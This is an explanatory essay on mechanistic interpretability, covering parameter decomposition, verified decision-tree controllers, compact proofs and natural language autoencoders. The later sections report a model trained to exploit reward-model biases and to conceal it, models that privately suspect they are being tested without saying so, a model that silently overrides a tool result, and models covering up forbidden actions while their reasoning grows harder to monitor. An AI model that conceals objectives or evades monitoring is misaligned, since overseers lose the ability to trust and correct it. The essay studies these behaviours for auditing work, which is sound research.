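Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix. It measures how well the matrix's input matches one pattern, v, and writes a second pattern, u, in proportion. If v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), an input of (3, 5) has a match of 3, so the subcomponent writes (0, 6). The full matrix is

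W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + ... + Δ,

where Δ is a remainder that training keeps small. The researchers set four requirements:

- Parameter-faithful: the pieces add up to the network's weights.
- Minimal: as few pieces as possible are important on any one input.
- Mechanistically faithful: every set of pieces that includes the important ones is enough to produce the network's output.
- Simple: each piece does as little as possible.

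A second network, which the researchers train alongside the subcomponents, gives each one an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. The test then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 - g) × r,

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while the tester can set one with an importance of 0 anywhere between off and fully on. Training penalises both high importances and changes in the output.

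In the four-part example, the test would reject A as the only important part. The tester could switch B off and leave C and D on, which lowers the score to -5. Raising B's importance to 1 prevents this, and the score then cannot fall below 1.

Nobody can try every combination of thousands of subcomponents. An earlier version of the method chose the values of r at random, so it could miss the few combinations that seriously damage the output. The new method adds an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find values of r that change the output as much as possible.

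### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to and from numbers. They divided its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, 205 mattered at any one token.

The resulting pieces don't make the whole model much shorter to write down. Judging by the sizes of the matrices, 10,000 subcomponents contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. The description is much shorter for each token, where 205 subcomponents contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, less than 3 percent of the 28 million. But the network used to determine which subcomponents matter has about 540 million parameters, going by its layer sizes, and nobody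 has explained how it works. Anyone using two-part codes to judge the decomposition would have to decide whether to count that network.

The table shows how well the subcomponents predict text. Lower loss is better, and the last column gives the share of the original model's training compute that was enough to reach the same loss.

| What is switched on | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
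| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, with the others partly on at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the important subcomponents gives a model no better than the original was after about an eighth of its training, even though the losses look close. Adversarial optimisation does far more damage. The KL divergence between the model's original and altered predictions, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. The decomposition is therefore only approximately faithful by its own standard.

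The method predicted text better than transcoders trained in the usual way, for a given number of active parts. That clear advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the methods the same training goals. When they raised the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, the number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders given more features used nearly all of them. This suggests that the number of subcomponents in use reflects something about the network, while the number of transcoder features in use depends largely on how many the researchers supply.

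### Six parts or 150

The case studies show most directly what a readable circuit can lose. For each prediction, the researchers searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve it. They did this once with an adversary and once by switching off all the other subcomponents.

| Prompt so far | Prediction | Model's probability | Parts kept, with adversary | Parts kept, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
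| The princess lost | her | 0.586 | 150 | 6 |
| The prince lost | his | 0.512 | 160 | 6 |
| < u , v | > | 0.547 | 158 | 14 |

The six-part graph for the princess example is easy to understand. Four parts carry information from "princess" to "lost" that a princess is female, and the other two detect that "lost" is a verb likely to precede a word such as "her". With all other parts turned off, the six give "her" a probability of 0.895. They also predict "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

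The small graph gives "her" a probability of 0.895, well above the full model's 0.586, which should make us suspicious. The full model also contains mechanisms that favour other words, and the small graph leaves out both these mechanisms and whatever suppresses them. When an adversary switched on some of the omitted parts, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The 150-part graph kept it at 0.443, which is much better but still below the model's 0.586, and the adversary took only four steps.

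Choosing the tests at random didn't solve the problem. A graph that the researchers pruned this way for the princess prompt had 14 parts, and its probability under attack also fell below 0.0005.

The bracket prompt shows that switching off everything outside a graph can hide a necessary step. Removing the important output subcomponents of the second attention layer from the full model lowers the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-part graph lowers it to 0.021 when an adversary controls the parts outside it, but leaves it at about 1 when those parts are all off. A researcher who used only the second, easier test would conclude that these subcomponents do nothing, even though the full model needs them.

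The sizes in the table depend on how heavily the search penalises each extra part, as well as on the model. For the princess prompt, the penalty was about 11 times as high in the search without an adversary, which must account for some of the gap between 6 and 150. For the bracket prompt, it was only twice as high.

Bushnaq and colleagues traced the main pathways through the 150-part graph but didn't try to understand all of it. Their six-part account is easy to follow but leaves out much of what the model does, and nobody has fully read the more accurate 150-part one. For this prediction, at least, the compression view doesn't yet have an explanation that is both short and faithful. A better description of the 150 parts could still provide one, since the researchers listed them but haven't looked for the shortest way to describe what the parts do together.

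### Influence is not computation

Even the larger graphs are attribution graphs. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining an attribution graph doesn't explain the network's computation, because the output can't be calculated from the graph alone. The edges estimate how much one part influences another but don't specify the functions that connect the parts.

Suppose a part receives a positive number x and returns the smaller of x and 1. If x is 5, the part returns 1. A small change in x doesn't affect the output, so an edge based on the gradient has a value of 0. But removing x would lower the output from 1 to 0. Attention heads can saturate in a similar way, so gradient-based graphs understate some influences.

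This argument helps those who defend exact restatements. Someone can run a decision tree with a million leaves on a new input, but not an attribution graph, even one with only six nodes. Supporters of the compression view can accept this and ask for something both short and executable, such as the three-line D-RASP program for finding the most frequent character. No one has yet produced such a program from the parts of a language model's attribution graph.

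### Adding explanations together

Researchers who explain one prompt at a time hope to combine the results into an account of the whole model. For this to work, if a set of parts S₁ explains input x₁ and S₂ explains x₂, the two sets together should still give the right output on both inputs. Robustness guarantees this, because any set that contains a robust explanation of an input must also work on that input.

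Explanations that rely on parts cancelling out don't combine in this way. Suppose part A alone appears to explain the first prompt in the four-part example, and the explanation of another prompt uses C. On the first prompt, the combined circuit gives 1 - 4 = -3, which is the wrong answer. If the first explanation had included both A and B, adding C would give 3, and the answer would still be right.

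Bushnaq and colleagues use an extreme case to show why the requirement has to be strict. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each training example that gives the right output on that example, then add one more set so that they all sum to the network's real weights. If only the set for the current example is on, the output is always correct. But these sets are just a lookup table and don't show how the network works. The strict test rejects them because switching on the sets for other examples ruins the output.

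An exact decision tree doesn't have this difficulty, because each input follows a single path and adding another path can't change the answer for that input. Together the paths give a complete account of the network's outputs, but almost every added path makes the account longer. Graphs of subcomponents, however, can share parts. The graphs for the princess and the prince have 95 parts in common at the same positions, so together they need 215 parts instead of 310. Supporters of the compression view hope to find this kind of sharing, although two nearly identical sentences are an easy case. Such sharing can also encourage those who accept very long explanations, since researchers could assemble a large account from small pieces and check each piece separately.

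It isn't clear how robust the pieces need to be. An adversary with too much freedom can exploit random noise in unused parts of a network and break even a good explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this in one of their tests by making the adversary use the same settings across a whole batch of inputs. They suggest requiring robustness only to the removals that researchers are likely to carry out, but concede that they have no fully satisfying answer. They also don't know whether their current decomposition is robust enough for its local explanations to add up.

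### A short list of weights can hide a long computation

The method is designed to find a short description of the weights that matter on each input, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation. The 205 subcomponents active at a typical token form 20,910 pairs, and a list of them doesn't show how any of them interact when their outputs pass through the network's nonlinear functions. Even if the list is short, the rules for those interactions could be long.

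A single subcomponent may also do more than it seems to. The researchers describe a theoretical network with 64 circuits in eight groups. The circuits in each group share neurons in a way that makes their weights add up to just one subcomponent. Counting important subcomponents would give no reason to separate these circuits, even though each does its own job on different inputs. The method therefore adds a penalty favouring subcomponents that matter less often. The researchers don't claim this penalty is the best one, and they know of no general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

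Critics of oversized surrogates can use this argument against a giant tree, since the tree's length may be a poor measure of how complicated the network's computation is. But the argument also weakens any claim that a network is simple because few of its features, neurons or subcomponents are active at once. Supporters of the compression view have to count the rules for how the parts interact, as well as the parts themselves, to show that an explanation is short in the relevant sense.

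Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version of the method could describe a model at several levels of detail. A short description would include only the parts with the largest effects, and longer ones would add parts until the description recovered the model's full performance. A short description would still be less accurate, but readers could see how much accuracy they lost by choosing it.

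## What can be done with a faithful description that no person can read

A computer can check a controller's decision tree to find out whether the controller will ever drop the pole it is balancing, so no person has to read the tree. Other people want to prove that a network is accurate, change something it does, or find out why it misbehaved. These jobs differ in whether they need a short description or a faithful one, and a computer can often do the reading.

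### Checking a controller by machine

In reinforcement learning, a network learns to control something by trial and error, guided by rewards. The resulting controllers can be very good, but proving anything about them is difficult. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used the network as a teacher for a decision tree and verified the tree instead. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats four steps:

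1. Run the current controller (first the network, then the latest tree) and record the situations it meets.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would choose, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
3. Resample the examples so that situations where the wrong action would be costly appear more often.
4. Fit a new decision tree to the sample.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. Its trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and got perfect scores on all three test problems. They were about a tenth the size of the trees from DAGGER, an older method that doesn't consider how serious each mistake would be.

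VIPER is designed to copy the network most closely where mistakes would lose the most reward. Bastani and colleagues show why with an artificial example. One controller disagrees with the original on only a few steps, however long the task lasts, but scores zero because those steps decide the reward. Another disagrees on a large share of the steps and still earns almost the maximum. The 31-node cart tree from 2017 likewise earned nearly the full reward despite its disagreements with the original controller.

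The researchers verified a different property in each problem.

| Problem | Property | What they simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Toy version of the video game Pong | The controller never loses | No opponent, and a slightly longer paddle |
| Atari Pong | Small changes to the input don't change the action | The tree reads symbolic quantities, not pixels |
| Pole on a cart | The system settles at its goal from any start within a certain region | A polynomial approximates the physics |

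In the toy game, a ball bounces around a field 30 units wide and 20 high, and the controller moves a paddle along the bottom. Bastani and colleagues prove that a ball that starts in the top half always returns there within 40 steps. The same proof applies after each return, so the controller can play forever. Between bounces the ball moves in a straight line, and each leaf of the tree names one action, so a computer can express the claim that some ball fails to return as a set of linear inequalities and search for a solution. If there is none, every ball that starts in the top half returns in time.

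The search found a game that the tree would lose, even though the tree had a perfect score. Nobody had to read the tree to find this flaw. The researchers showed that slightly lengthening the paddle fixed the problem, so the guarantee applies to an easier game than the original.

These proofs apply only to the tree, and the network may behave differently, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the tree. This kind of verification therefore doesn't need a faithful surrogate, only one that performs well and is small enough for the solver. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't offer the best available trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't work through a deep VIPER tree themselves, even though one can always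 compute the rules that led it to an action. The proofs don't depend on people being able to read the tree.

### When the network has to stay in charge

A surrogate can guarantee something about a network only if it matches the network exactly. The controller trees that Chang and colleagues build do, so anything a computer proves about a tree is also true of its network.

Their one-unit controller shows how the conversion helps a solver. To describe the network, the solver needs an extra variable z for the hidden unit's output, conditions that z is at least 0, is at least v, and equals either 0 or v, and further conditions linking z to the action. The tree links v to the action directly, so the solver doesn't need z or its conditions. Checking 50 time steps takes 50 copies of the controller, so using the tree removes 50 of these variables and their conditions.

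A person can understand the one-unit controller's tree in seconds. Yet in the most direct form of verification, the solver needed more than 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours) to check the car's behaviour over more than 64 steps with the tree. With the network, it exceeded that limit for anything over 38 steps. For the pole, the solver could not check any controller beyond ten steps in the time allowed. Evidently, a controller's description can be exact and easy to read while its behaviour is still very hard for a machine to check, because much of the difficulty comes from the system the controller acts on.

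Chang and colleagues got further by approximating. After every step or two, the computer draws a box around all the states the system could have reached, then starts again from the box. The box also contains states that the system can't reach, so the method may fail to verify a safe controller, but it won't pass an unsafe one. The method covered 200 steps for the car and 25 for the pole. For the pole, the tree was only about twice as fast as the network.

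### Proofs that depend on understanding

Verifying a tree doesn't require anyone to know why it works, but Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* that short proofs about a transformer do require that understanding. They trained small transformers on Max-of-K, the task of reading K numbers and outputting the largest, and then proved lower bounds on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95 percent of inputs".

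The simplest proof runs the network on every input. If each list has K = 4 numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 = 16,777,216 lists to try. With ten numbers in each list, there would be more than 10^18. Trying every list gives the network's exact accuracy, but the proof is as long as it could be and doesn't use any knowledge of how the network works.

A simplified network shows how understanding shortens the proof. Suppose an attention head gives each number a score, that larger numbers get higher scores, and that the network outputs whichever number receives at least 98 percent of the attention. Attention is proportional to e^score. If each number's score is at least 5 above the score of the number below it, the largest number in a list of four gets at least

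1 / (1 + 3e^(-5)) = 0.98

of the attention. A proof now has to check only 63 gaps between neighbouring scores, instead of nearly 17 million lists. But nobody could write this proof without first noticing that the head ranks numbers by size.

Now suppose the scores for 40 and 41 differ by only 0.5, which is too small a gap. The shortest way to fix the proof is to count every list whose largest number is 41 as an error. There are 285,935 of these, so the proof can guarantee only 98.3 percent accuracy, even if the network gets most of them right. A slightly longer proof counts only the 20,174 of those lists that also contain 40 as errors, which raises the guarantee to 99.88 percent. Adding cases makes the proof longer and the bound tighter, until the proof has a case for every list and the bound is exact.

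Gross and colleagues measured this trade-off with 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, tested on networks trained from 151 random starting points and with four values of K. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. They checked these connections by examining some of the proofs in detail.

This gives supporters of the compression view a reason to value brevity that is unrelated to human memory. A computer checks the proof, and we can measure the proof's length and the tightness of its bound without judging whether it is illuminating to anyone. It also helps defenders of exact restatements, because an exact tree allows a proof with one case per leaf, which is long but loses no accuracy.

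The method has a serious weakness, which Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. A trained network follows its mechanism only roughly, and the deviations have no pattern that a short proof could use, so the proof has to assume the worst about each of them. Suppose ten deviations each shift a score up or down by 0.1. If their directions are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.3, but a proof based only on their sizes must allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will usually be right, but the proof will fail. A large language model has far more of these deviations than a transformer that picks the largest of a few numbers.

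### Counting surprise

Surprise accounting does not require certainty. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, proposed it in 2024. It scores an explanation by adding the amount of information in the explanation to the surprise that remains once someone has it. A lower total is better. The sum resembles a two-part code, but the explanation is of a striking fact about a network, such as its high accuracy, and not necessarily of its whole input-output function.

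Suppose a network outputs yes or no for each of 1,024 inputs, and the output is always yes. Someone who expected each output to be like a fair coin flip would measure 1,024 bits of surprise, one per output. There are several ways to explain this result.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A record of every answer | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
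| "The output is on if either of two units is on, and one of them always is" | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A rougher account that makes each yes 99 percent likely | 15 | 15 | 30 |

(The lengths of the last two explanations are hypothetical.) The record is perfectly accurate but gains nothing, because it takes 1,024 bits of explanation to remove 1,024 bits of surprise. The exact decision tree for the parity of 20 bits has the same problem, because it needs a separate leaf for every input. The rough account does as well as the exact one, although it can't be used to prove anything about a particular input.

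An explanation of this kind can treat structureless errors as noise. It can assume that the ten deviations are unrelated and will usually add up to about 0.3. If they don't, the remaining surprise is higher. A proof would have to establish that assumption before using it.

The surprise accounting score doesn't depend on whether a person can read the explanation, and it has no fixed limit on length. A million-bit explanation scores well if it removes a billion bits of surprise. Someone who accepts this method could therefore accept an explanation of a language model that fills thousands of volumes, while rejecting a much smaller tree that only lists answers. This seems to me the most reasonable way to separate the demand for compression from the demand for readability, although it doesn't make good explanations easier to find.

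### Editing a network

To edit a description, a person has to find the right part and know what it does, but doesn't have to read the rest. The edit also has to carry over to the network, which rules out many surrogates.

If a decision tree gives a bad answer, changing one leaf corrects it. But the network's weights affect many leaves, so there may be no small change to the weights that has the same effect. In that case, the owner would have to replace the network with the edited tree. Trees are also poorly suited to general changes. Reversing every answer of the parity tree requires editing every leaf, while the short program only needs 1 added to the sum.

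*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* argues that transcoders make precise edits difficult because they compute their outputs with a different kind of function from the network's. This makes it hard to translate a change to a transcoder feature into a change to the network's weights. Adversarial parameter decomposition avoids this problem by dividing up the weights themselves.

The arithmetic is simple. Take the earlier subcomponent that reads v = (1, 0) and writes u = (0, 2). If a researcher replaces u with (2, 0), its output for the input (3, 5) changes from (0, 6) to (6, 0). An input of (0, 5) doesn't match v, so the subcomponent writes nothing before or after the edit. The researcher makes the change in the real network by adding

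(u_new - u_old)vᵀ

to the weight matrix. Nothing else in the matrix has to change.

Bushnaq and colleagues used their understanding of the subcomponents to rewrite by hand the part of their 67-million-parameter model involved in predicting emotions. They present the edit as a proof of concept that people can change a model's parameters in a predictable and interpretable way. The edit covers one behaviour in a four-layer model, so it is little evidence about larger models. But it supports their account of the weights more strongly than a readable diagram would, because a wrong account would probably have led to the wrong edit.

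A description with short, understandable pieces is therefore better for editing, however many pieces it has. Nobody had to read all of the roughly 10,000 subcomponents in use. But if one subcomponent serves several circuits, an edit meant for one circuit will also change the others.

### Translating activations into text

An AI system can read far more than a person can, and it can also write descriptions for others to read. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models at Anthropic to write such descriptions. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. The first receives the model's running total at one layer and one token and describes it in fewer than 500 tokens of text. The second tries to reconstruct the original numbers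 from the text alone.

If h is the original list of numbers and ĥ is the reconstruction, training reduces the average squared distance between them. The score is

1 - (average squared error) / (variance of h),

so it is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The finished autoencoders score between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not reward readable text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues get readable text by first training both parts on ordinary summaries, and by penalising the writer for drifting too far from its starting point. When they left out the summaries in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving, so the descriptions were carrying more information even though no person could read them.

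The researchers then checked whether the readable descriptions contained a hidden code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly the same during training while reconstruction improved, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't mean that a given sentence is more likely to be true. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than claims about specific details,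 and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more reliable.

Because of these errors, the researchers treat the text as a source of hypotheses and test them in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian well before it began its answer. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language.

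In another case, the model had to report a tool's result for a calculation. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was looking back at its own result. An attribution graph supported this, since an "ends in 91" feature from the earlier calculation outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool. The researchers knew from the descriptions what to look for, so they could use a small part of a large graph.

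The researchers also tested descriptions by editing them. Claude was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line mentioned rabbits. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time. Unlike Bushnaq's edit, it changes one response without changing the weights.

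### AI agents as auditors

In a harder test, an AI agent used the descriptions to investigate a model with a known flaw. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 such biases, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

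An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the root cause of this behaviour. Depending on the experiment, it could question the model, search its training data, examine features from a sparse autoencoder, or read descriptions from a natural language autoencoder. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

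Agents with the descriptions could find the root cause without access to the training data, something the researchers had not reliably seen agents do with earlier tools. The descriptions also helped agents that could search all of the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in either case. They had features for particular biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. But the descriptions didn't help agents find many more individual biases, and agents that could search only the early training data did just as well without the descriptions.

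Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded the agents' reports against a fixed rubric. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until Claude's grades matched theirs. They had also extended an older rubric to give more credit for evidence from inside the model being studied, which they thought the older version undervalued. That change seems reasonable, but it favors the kind of tool they were testing.

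This is better evidence than the earlier case studies because the planted objective meant there was a correct answer to find. But the researchers used some knowledge of that answer when they chose to train the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer often included particular biases but not reward models, so an auditor who didn't know where to look might have missed the root cause.

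The researchers had no known answers to check against for whether a model privately suspects that it is being tested, so they changed conditions that should affect the suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. They took 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions indicated awareness of a test. This happened in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven where the model never voiced any suspicion. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate.

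But in one evaluation, the method missed suspicions that the model stated openly, partly because the 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the percentages are useful for comparing conditions but don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

This sort of investigation has not required a complete or exact description. An agent can discard most of what it reads and follow up a promising clue. If the agent can test the clue, a false one does little harm beyond wasting time. Proving that a model has no hidden objective would require a more complete description, since one that leaves out 20 to 40 percent of the variance could leave out the objective.

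### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards this kind of work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3), Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

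Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with whether complete accounts are possible. Researchers have usually monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so, and they need answers before a full account of its mechanisms is available.

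A year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had announced a similar change from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Two leading teams have chosen partial descriptions that people can use now over complete ones they might be able to use later. Their choice is evidence about what is practical under time pressure, but it doesn't show that a longer and more faithful description would fail to explain a model, or that it would be useless if an AI system could read it.

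Some researchers are more optimistic about complete accounts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the research company Goodfire, presents the working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its natural, legible parts. Many researchers had concluded that networks short of space pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, and that separating them required a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, seemed interpretable, but 99 to 100 percent were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data.

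Cammarata believes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and wants AI agents to test explanations of neurons and circuits by running very large numbers of experiments. A description in terms of the network's own neurons would at least avoid replacing its parts with invented ones. But a model of that size has millions of neurons, and someone who understood each one separately would still need to know how they work together. No person could read the whole description, so agents would have to do most of the reading as well as the experiments.
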